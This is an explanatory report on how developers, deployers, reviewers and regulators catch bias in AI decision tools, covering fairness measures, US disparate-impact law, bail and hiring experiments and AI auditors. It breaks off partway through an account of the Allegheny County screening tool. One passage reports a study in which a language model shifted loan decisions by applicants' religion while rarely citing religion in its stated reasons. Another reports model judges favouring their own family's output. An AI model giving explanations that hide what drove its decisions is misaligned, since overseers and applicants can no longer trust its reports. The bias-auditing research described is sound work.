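# Human review of AI decisions: how developers, owners, users and regulators catch and correct bias

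## What counts as a biased AI decision, and who is in the loop?

Human review of AI decisions means placing a person between an automated system and the people its output affects. Employers use AI systems to rank job applicants, lenders to score borrowers, benefit agencies to flag suspicious claims, and police forces to match faces. The output is often only a recommendation, such as a score, a rank, a flag or a proposed decision. An employee then either accepts it or makes a different decision, which is called an override. Lawmakers and companies usually rely on that employee to guard against unfair results.

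In this report, bias means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people that is unfair by a stated measure. One wrongly rejected applicant is not enough to show bias. Nor is a pattern of different outcomes, since a lender may reject more people in one town than in the next only because their incomes are lower. Many disputes about biased AI are between people who accept the same figures but disagree about which measure of fairness to use.

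### From data to outcome

Suppose a company has 2,000 applicants and buys a screening tool. The tool uses a model, a statistical program that finds patterns in examples. The developer trained the model on past employees' application forms and their later job performance. The model gives each new application a score. The company picks a threshold, and the tool recommends interviewing everyone who scores above it. A recruiter goes through the recommendations, changes a few and sends the invitations. A year later, the company knows how well its new hires have done, but it knows almost nothing about the people it turned away. Its records therefore don't show the errors that harm applicants most, which are rejections of people who would have done the job well.

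In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat prediction, recommendation, decision and execution as separate stages. The separation is useful because bias can enter at any stage, and someone who checks a late stage may not see the earlier ones.

Developers first choose what a model will predict. They cannot train it to predict "good employee", because no database has such a column, so they pick something that is recorded, such as a manager's rating or whether the person stayed a year. That choice can introduce bias, as it did in a widely used health-care program. Its developers wanted to find patients with complex needs and had the model predict costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost less than White patients who were just as ill, so the program passed over many Black patients. Having the model predict something closer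 to actual need almost doubled the number of Black patients it selected.

Training data are another source of bias. Records of past decisions carry past prejudice. Between 1982 and 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in London assessed applicants with a computer program that followed historical admissions patterns, and it shut out as many as 60 women and members of ethnic minorities a year. Training data can also be too limited. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, says the data behind current hiring tools do not sufficiently reflect all workers.

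An AI system can still be biased after the columns for sex and race are deleted, because other columns hold much of the same information. A postcode can indicate ethnicity, and a career break can indicate motherhood. An Amazon résumé screener marked down applications containing the word "women".

Choosing the threshold affects how groups of people are treated, even though it looks like a technical setting. If two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are more spread out, the choice between a strict and a lenient cut-off will change how the groups fare relative to each other.

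The population of applicants also changes. In a recession, many applicants are capable people who have been out of work for a year, so an employment gap that once indicated unreliability now indicates bad luck. The software then makes different errors than it did at launch, even though it hasn't changed.

The last person in the loop is the reviewer, who may follow the tool even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). Reviewers may also follow it selectively, accepting the recommendations that fit their prejudices and overriding the rest.

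### Who sees what, and who can change it

The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, is the organisation that builds and supplies the system. Its engineers can inspect the training data and test the model, and they are usually the only people who can change the model's target or retrain it. They seldom learn what happened to applicants at a customer's firm unless the customer sends back the results.

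The owner, called the "deployer" in EU and Colorado law, runs the system and makes decisions with it. Unlike the developer, the owner has access to the real applicants and outcomes. It sets the threshold, chooses the reviewers and their workload, and can switch the tool off. But it often has no good explanation for a particular low score. Burrows warns of systems that reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

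"User" covers two different groups. The reviewer is the employee who sees the recommendation and can accept or change it, generally one file at a time. The affected person is the applicant, claimant, patient or suspect whom the decision is about. Affected people know things about their own cases that no one else knows, and they can correct an error, appeal or sue, but they cannot see how others fared. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that they may not even know software had a part in the decision.

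A regulator can demand records, compel a change and compare one firm with another, but how much it sees depends on what the law makes firms keep and report. Since 1966 large American employers have sent the EEOC yearly counts of their workers by race, ethnicity and sex for each job category. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish these reports, and on 8 December its members voted 2–1 to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Investigators had often begun inquiries by looking at these figures. Andrea Lucas, the chair, says the agency can still subpoena such data. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied that discrimination will become harder to prove. The reports covered employees and not applicants, so they could not have exposed a biased screening tool directly. They could show that a firm employed unusually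 few women in some job, which is a reason to ask for the applicant records.

People can see a problem with an AI system without having the power to fix it. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds fared worst. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

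### In, on and over the loop

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary, but it does not specify where in the process that person is placed.

With a human in the loop, a person approves or changes each decision before it takes effect, as the recruiter does when reviewing every recommendation. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and handles exceptions. A benefits office might let software settle routine claims and pass a claim to a caseworker when an applicant's income records conflict. This only works if the exceptions reach the caseworker. The EDPS is sceptical that they will, because systems often cannot assess the limits of their own competence, and even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built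 in a handover.

A human over the loop, often a committee, decides what the system is for, sets its threshold, reads the statistics on its results and can withdraw it, but does not handle live cases. People use this term less consistently than the other two.

The reviewer's position matters because a difference in rates between groups can't be seen in a single file. A person in the loop is well placed to notice that an applicant's degree is missing from the record. Someone over the loop won't see that error but is well placed to notice that the tool recommends women less often than men.

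A person can also be formally in the loop but have little influence on decisions. From 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used a program called HART to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but, according to the EDPS, frequently followed the program. Some researchers call this arrangement "quasi-automation". Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says owners should presume that the system is making the decisions and design oversight accordingly. For human review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different decision.

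### A hiring tool with a gap

In the screening tool example, 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants belong to group A and 1,000 to group B. The tool recommends 300 people from A and 210 from B. A group's selection rate is the share of the group that gets the favourable outcome, so the rate is 30% for A and 21% for B. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. For B, this is 21/30, or 0.70.

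The recruiters probably wouldn't notice the gap. A recruiter who handles 20 files from each group should expect to see about six recommendations for A and four for B, and chance can easily hide a difference that small. In nearly a third of such batches, group B would do as well as group A or better. But across all 2,000 applicants, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap.

American regulators assess this ratio with a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978 and which appear in the regulations of the EEOC (2024). Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold, and Group B would have needed 240 recommendations to reach it.

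The rule is only a rough guide, and the Guidelines allow for exceptions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. If three of ten applicants in one group are recommended and two of ten in another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more recommendation in the second group would close the gap. A failing ratio does not by itself establish that the employer has discriminated. The employer can still validate the procedure, for instance with a study showing that scores correlate with important elements of job performance. Evidence that supports using a score as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to support ranking people by it.

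Under one provision, the agencies look first at the result of the whole selection process, the "bottom line". If recruiters overrode enough recommendations to lift group B's final selection rate to 24% while A's stayed at 30%, the agencies would not usually go on to examine the tool separately. The owner's tool could therefore stay biased while the final rates looked acceptable, as long as recruiters kept overriding enough of its recommendations.

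### Does a gap count by itself?

What counts as a biased decision is currently the subject of a legal fight in the United States. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", which lawyers call disparate impact. Congress wrote the procedure for proving it into the statute in 1991. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI.

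In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office argues that a disparity matters only as evidence of intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Its main reason is that disparate-impact liability pressures employers to reduce disparities by treating people differently according to race. It cites a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven, Connecticut, had unlawfully discriminated by throwing out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had outscored the rest.

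The worry is reasonable. For an owner who sees 0.70 on a dashboard, the easiest fix is to lower the threshold for group B. But the Office of Legal Counsel's standard would leave little of the test in place for AI tools. Any model that predicts something about job performance has some plausible connection with the job, and when bias comes from old data, there is no intent to discover.

The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, and its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal went to the White House for review. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules. The statute has not changed, though, and National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda*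 (2026) emphasizes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) advises employers against reading the June opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools. The impact ratio will therefore probably stay in use even after the regulation that popularized it is rescinded. It is also still the easiest measure to compute, because it doesn't require knowing who was qualified.

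### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose 400 applicants in group A and 280 in group B are qualified for the job, and the tool recommends 240 of those in group A and 168 of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended | 300 | 210 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |
| Qualified | 400 | 280 |
| Qualified and recommended | 240 | 168 |
| True positive rate (share of the qualified whom the tool recommends) | 60% | 60% |
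| Share of recommendations that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Unqualified but recommended | 60 of 600 | 42 of 720 |
| False positive rate (share of the unqualified whom the tool recommends) | 10% | 5.8% |

The developer can now offer a decent defence. In both groups, a qualified person has a 60% chance of being recommended, and 80% of recommendations are right. A critic can answer, also correctly and from the same table, that group B still gets 30% fewer interviews, and that an unqualified member of group A is nearly twice as likely to be recommended as an unqualified member of group B.

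No amount of engineering will make them agree, because the measures are tied together. Count the people who are both qualified and recommended. They equal the selection rate times the share of recommendations that are right, and they also equal the base rate (the share of the group that is qualified) times the true positive rate:

selection rate × share right = base rate × true positive rate

For group A that is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.40 × 0.60. For group B it is 0.21 × 0.80 = 0.28 × 0.60. If the share right and the true positive rate match across groups, the selection rates have to stand in the same proportion as the base rates, and 0.28/0.40 is 0.70. The whole impact ratio in this example comes from the base rates. The false positive rate follows too:

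false positive rate = true positive rate × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − share right) ÷ share right]

With different base rates and the other two quantities equal, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never recommends an unqualified person.

Closing the gap in selection rates opens a gap in another measure. Suppose the owner requires equal selection rates, so the tool recommends 300 people from group B. If it still finds 60% of the qualified applicants, only 168 of those 300 recommendations are right, or 56%, compared with 80% for group A. To keep 80% of them right, it would have to find 240 of B's 280 qualified applicants, or 86%, while it finds 60% of A's.

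The owner might instead want equal error rates. Raising B's false positive rate to 10% means recommending 72 unqualified people from B instead of 42. This brings the total recommended from B to 240 and the impact ratio to exactly 0.80. The tool now meets the four-fifths threshold, but no additional qualified people from group B get interviews.

A public dispute of this kind broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as higher-risk as it was white defendants. Northpointe, the maker, argued that the program was fair because a given score meant much the same for both groups. The two sides were using different measures of fairness from the table. The choice of measure depends on whom the error harms. A false positive in hiring gives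 someone an undeserved interview, whereas in a courtroom it can lead to an undeserved stay in jail.

### When "qualified" is the biased part

The 400 and the 280 depend on people's judgments, though we have so far treated them as facts about the applicants. If "qualified" means that similar people earned good ratings from past managers, and those managers rated group B unfairly low, the base rates differ partly because of those ratings.

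Suppose 400 people in group B are actually qualified, the same number as in A, but the records miss 120 of them. The tool has recommended 210 people from B. If all 210 were qualified, the true positive rate for B would be 210 out of 400, or 52.5%. If only the 168 whom the records recognise were qualified, it would be 42%. Both rates are below A's 60%, so the equal treatment that the developer pointed to no longer holds, even though the tool and its recommendations are unchanged.

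No calculation from the table can detect this, because every row below the selection rates depends on the suspect label. Validation can fail in the same way. A study that correlates scores with managers' ratings will find a good correlation when the model has learned the managers' prejudice. Burrows asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?", and the ratings cannot be used to validate themselves. An owner needs independent evidence, such as output or error counts that managers don't fill in, or a trial in which the company interviews a few randomly chosen people whom the tool rejected.

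## Why keep people reviewing AI decisions?

A model can predict its target accurately even when the target is the wrong one, as with the hiring tool trained on unfair ratings or the health-care program that predicted costs.

### Accurate about the wrong thing

Studies usually check tools that predict reoffending against new arrests or convictions, but many crimes never reach the records, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts. For example, suppose 30 of every 100 released defendants commit another crime in each of two districts. If police patrol one district more heavily, they might catch 20 of the 30 there and only 10 in the other. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly will then rate people from the first district as twice as risky, and checking its predictions against arrest records won't reveal the error.

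Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that don't depend on police resources, such as whether a defendant turned up in court. Data on these outcomes are better, but they don't measure harm, since a defendant can miss a hearing without harming anyone.

Someone has to notice these problems, and a person reviewing individual decisions probably won't. A judge with one defendant's file, for example, cannot see how many offences went unrecorded across a district. This is a good argument for having people "over the loop", who oversee the whole system and ask what it predicts and where its data came from. It is a much weaker argument for having a person approve each decision.

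### Facts that aren't in the file

The usual argument for reviewing individual cases is that a reviewer can find out things that are missing from the model's data. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give the example of a teacher whose student keeps doing badly. The teacher talks to the student, learns that they are caring for siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. A better forecast of the student's grades would not have revealed the cause or led to the extension.

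Binns (2018) argues in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession* that statistical patterns hold for populations, so even if everyone so far with a given set of features has defaulted on a loan, the next person with those features might repay. In an experiment by Binns and colleagues, one participant said "He isn't the same person" when objecting to a loan refusal on this ground.

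Binns argues that a developer may not be able to make a model catch the exceptions by adding data, because the data may never exist. A lender, for example, has no repayment records for the people it turned away. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that any rule in use will probably misjudge somebody, because a decision-maker who could pick out the exceptions in advance would correct the rule.

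One argument for human review appeals to individual justice, which means deciding each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can serve this ideal. He is right that statistical models can't, since they treat any two people with the same inputs alike, however many inputs there are. It is less obvious that people can, since an experienced loan officer also generalises from earlier borrowers.

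Individual justice can also conflict with consistency, and Binns worries that owners will apply human judgment unevenly. If reviewers consider some applicants carefully but rely on the score for others, some groups may also get less of the reviewers' attention than others.

Researchers can measure whether reviewers' extra knowledge improves decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in an American city who saw an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. They compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the estimated rate if the algorithm had released the same number. This separates a judge's skill at choosing whom to release from the judge's leniency. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the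 algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, describes some of what the better judges did. They considered drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail, which the algorithm did not. They also released more people on conditions such as drug treatment, which resembles what the teacher did. The weaker judges reacted to events unrelated to the case. After hearing that a defendant in another case had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they cut their release rate for other people by around 12 percentage points.

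So facts outside the file can help, but only if the reviewer can tell which ones matter. Owners can't easily identify such reviewers from their CVs. The two groups of judges had similar politics and years of experience, although the weaker ones had more often worked in law enforcement. An owner would have to measure how each reviewer's overrides turn out.

### Someone has to answer for the choice

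Calculation can't settle whether the hiring tool in the earlier example should equalise selection rates or error rates, or where a court should set the threshold for "high risk". With a low threshold, the court will jail more people who would not have reoffended, and with a high one it will release more people who go on to reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative rather than empirical. Whoever makes it should be accountable to voters, customers or a court. An AI system can't be held to account in this way because, as Corrêa and colleagues note, it has no legal personhood and therefore no liability.

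People can disagree even about which disparities deserve attention. Audits usually focus on high-stakes settings, such as hiring, and on the size of the disparity. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) also looks for disparities in everyday activities, and tests whether setting and size account for which cases people care about.

The argument is strong, but it doesn't support letting reviewers decide what is fair case by case. If twenty recruiters each apply their own idea of fairness, an applicant's chances depend on who opens the application. The owner should openly choose one standard of fairness for all reviewers to apply.

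### Reasons and appeals

A rejected borrower wants to know why and to be able to dispute the decision with a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) writes that American law is moving in the same direction but that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely.

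In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same software, DocBot, to write treatment plans. One fully automates the plans, and the other has doctors review them. People generally feel more comfortable with the second. They tend to assume that a doctor can explain the plan, might be persuaded to change it, and will be accountable if it goes wrong. If the doctor can't explain DocBot's plan or has no authority to change it, the patients' extra trust is misplaced.

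Human explanations can be unreliable too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another experiment, a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three quarters of participants.

The case for a human explanation therefore rests on the affected person being able to dispute it with someone who must respond and can reverse the decision, not on its being more honest than a machine's. This requires someone to be available when a person objects, but not to read every file. It also puts the burden of objecting on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom won't know they can object.

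### People are biased too

The best-known evidence against relying on human judgment comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They trained a model to predict what defendants would do if released on bail, then estimated what would have happened if courts had followed its predictions.

Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Judges may also jail people because of things they see in court, such as a gang tattoo, so jailed defendants may be riskier than released ones who look identical on paper. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues relied on defendants coming before strict or lenient judges more or less at random. The lenient judges released some of the kinds of people whom strict judges jailed, so the researchers could use records of how those people behaved.

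In the simulation, using the model could cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with the same number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people who faced a minor one. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk rather than only the next-riskiest, which is hard to defend as a considered view about how much risk to accept. A model that the researchers trained only to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it learned how they usually decided but didn't repeat their lapses.

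The bail study's results come from a simulation using a model the researchers built themselves. Tools that courts use have done less well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which tested the Public Safety Assessment across 1,891 cases. When judges saw the tool's recommendations, they followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates on reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases without the tool. Used alone, the tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did. The bail study shows that a good model can predict better than judges, but an owner still has to check whether its own model is good.

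### Proof before adoption

Green (2021) makes a different objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining it. He concludes from experiments on reviewers that people can't reliably do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies make things worse by lending legitimacy to flawed tools.

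An agency can praise software as more objective than its staff and then, when someone complains, point out that the staff make the final decision. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, but also described it as only a "second opinion". After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigators.

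In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. It would also have to show by experiment, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that reviewers can do the job it assigns them. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. He argues that even ideal reviewers would not fix an unjust system and would make it harder to oppose.

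Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, however, finds little sign that judges rely too heavily on algorithms, and one study found that the recommendations lost influence over time. But a judge who ignores good advice is also a weak safeguard, so Green's demand for evidence still stands. His remedy is harder to apply outside government, since a private lender has no city council to approve its plans. A test before launch also goes out of date when the applicants change. Green calls for agencies to keep monitoring overrides after adoption, and for many owners that may matter more than the initial proof.

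Financial regulators have reached a similar position. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants had warned the Bank of England that human review was failing to keep up as AI use grew. In May, officials from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in each loop. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that regulators called checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI and wanted firms to assign responsibility for the whole process.

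The law firm Freshfields says that an FSB draft report lists six forms of human oversight, including approval of every decision, "kill switches" and ways to contest an output. An executive who is accountable for an AI system's decisions still needs some way to find bias in them.

### Could a second AI system do the reviewing?

AI checkers already have a clear advantage over people at finding patterns across many cases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from language models. One model reads a few applications and suggests features that might sway a decision, such as religion or formal writing. For each feature, the system writes two versions of each application that differ in that feature and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports features that shift the model's decisions by more than chance would explain but seldom appear in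 its stated reasons.

The researchers tried it on seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. No loan officer would find an effect that small by reading files, and the model's explanations would usually not have revealed it.

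AI models used to check other models have biases of their own. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which language models favoured applications written by their own model family regardless of quality. The measured bias ranged from 67% to 82%. An owner who checks one model with another from the same family may therefore get the same mistake from both.

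Choosing a different model as an auditor isn't simple either. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested models as auditors of one another's judgments and found that the model with the least bias on its own was not the best auditor. No auditor was best against every type of bias, so an owner needs some idea of which biases to look for before choosing one. Telling a model to be fair may not help much. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites work by Karvonen and Marks in which anti-bias instructions reduced hiring disparities in simplified tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail.

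*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a tool that checks individual hiring decisions for bias. The paper recommends that a person review the decisions the tool flags, because a false alarm could harm the candidates the tool is meant to protect. The tool misses harm if its threshold is too lax and sends reviewers too many cases if it is too strict. A threshold that suited one set of data worked poorly on another, so each owner would have to calibrate its own.

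### What a perfect checker would leave to people

Developers may fix these faults. A perfect checker would catch every recommendation that was wrong or unfair by whatever target and fairness measure the owner supplied.

The argument from missing facts would be much weaker if a checker caught every exception. Software can prompt an applicant to explain a career gap, and such a checker would approve the borrower who was going to repay. Binns's claim that individual justice needs human judgment would remain, but it is a moral claim, so greater accuracy could neither prove nor refute it.

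The argument about wrong targets would partly hold. Given a measure of patients' needs, the checker could detect that cost is a poor substitute, but people would still have to decide that the program should serve need.

Even with a perfect checker, people would have to make that decision themselves, just as they would have to choose between fairness measures. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave it to a later audit to judge whether the shift is unfair. Their checker found that one model favoured applicants with better Spanish. Whether that is unfair depends on the job and on who decides what it requires.

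Appeals to people would also remain, though there would be fewer. A machine could accurately explain to a rejected applicant why the tool scored her low. But if she accepts the explanation and objects to the fairness measure itself, she needs to reach a person with the authority to change it. Corrêa and colleagues argue that keeping people involved may remain a deliberate choice even if automated oversight becomes feasible. These reasons support keeping the people who set the standard and those who hear objections, without requiring either group to approve every recommendation.

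## How often do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies let software reject applicants without human review. The researchers ran an experiment to see how reviewers respond when the software favours one race.

### Five résumés, three picks

The researchers recruited people online in the United States and asked them to act as recruiters. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. Other raters had judged these four men's work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate plainly lacked the qualifications, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios,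 participants had to pick two candidates of one race and one of the other, which showed which race they favoured.

Participants did this four times, first without AI and then, in random order, with recommendations from a neutral AI, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one. The neutral AI recommended one candidate of each race. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The researchers simulated all of these recommendations. For the moderate bias, they measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, then copied or reversed those rates.

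The final data cover 528 people and 1,526 scenarios. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant picked more white than non-white candidates, for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner and low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
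| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time, so they corrected essentially none of the bias.

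Reviewers resisted severe bias a little. They moved about four fifths of the way from their unaided choices to the AI's for high-status jobs, and between two thirds and three quarters of the way for low-status jobs.

A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the other group. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant resisted severe bias that matched familiar stereotypes, with white candidates in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones. Their choices shifted by only 4% on average, compared with 49.3% when equally severe bias ran against the stereotypes.

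The experiment was a hard test for reviewers. The four real candidates were equally good, so their résumés gave participants no reason to override the AI. Each participant saw a severely biased AI only once, so they had no chance to notice a pattern. Even a participant who noticed the bias couldn't choose an even split, because the task didn't allow one. But real shortlists also contain near-ties, and if a tool favors the same group in most of them, other candidates will miss out on many interviews.

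### Professionals who knew which AI they had

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people who make such decisions for a living. The participants were 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The applicants in this experiment were real people. Earlier in 2023, 528 members of the public (coincidentally the same as Wilson's number) had solved as many sums as they could in five minutes. They had also played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and lenders earned more if the borrower had repaid more.

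About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third used a "generic" AI, which considered gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, somewhat less strongly, Germans. The rest used a "fair" AI, which the researchers had trained without gender and nationality data. It was fair only in the sense that it didn't use these directly, since income could still partly stand in for them. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

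The warning had no visible effect. The professionals followed both AIs equally often and rated them as equally fair. They didn't follow either one closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Their independence didn't lead to better choices. Without AI, the lenders' choices didn't earn significantly more than random picks would have, and having an AI didn't improve them. Lenders with the generic AI chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while following every recommendation would have brought 120. The 120 figure may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test it.

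Even this weak influence changed who got picked. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The generic AI pushed choices towards men and Germans, at the expense of Italian applicants.

How far it pushed them towards men is less clear. The researchers conclude in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that it produced discrimination against women. They describe a smaller bias against men overall, and a bias against women among male professionals, in the detailed results of the 2025 report.

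Before making any choices, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and they acted on those preferences about as strongly with either AI as without one. German professionals remained biased against Italians when the fair AI ignored nationality. An owner who buys a fair AI can therefore still get biased decisions, and testing the AI alone won't reveal them.

Gaudeul and colleagues see more "algorithm aversion" here, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, than automation bias.

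### Overriding the wrong recommendations

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that participants were less likely to step in when a recommendation was badly wrong. This matters because reviewers who seldom override could still be useful if they corrected the worst recommendations. In the experiment, 292 students at ETH Zurich read short personal profiles and predicted how well each person had done in a maths test. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and some of them could adjust it.

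The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones, and when they did adjust them, they tended to make smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova report that the adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Yet students who could adjust the estimates were more confident in their predictions, and they were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm over an equally accurate person.

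The experiment suggests why a reviewer might miss the worst cases. A large error probably involves an unusual person with an ordinary-looking profile, and a student who saw only the profile couldn't have known that the person was unusual. However, the experiment didn't measure bias between groups, and people don't forecast strangers' test scores as a job.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Reviewers did better in some older field studies. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It used county records, such as earlier reports and parents' criminal histories, to predict whether a child would end up in foster care or whether someone would report the family again, and gave a score from 1 to 20. Staff used the score and what the caller had told them to decide whether to investigate. For the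 highest scores, an investigation was the default and only a supervisor could override it.

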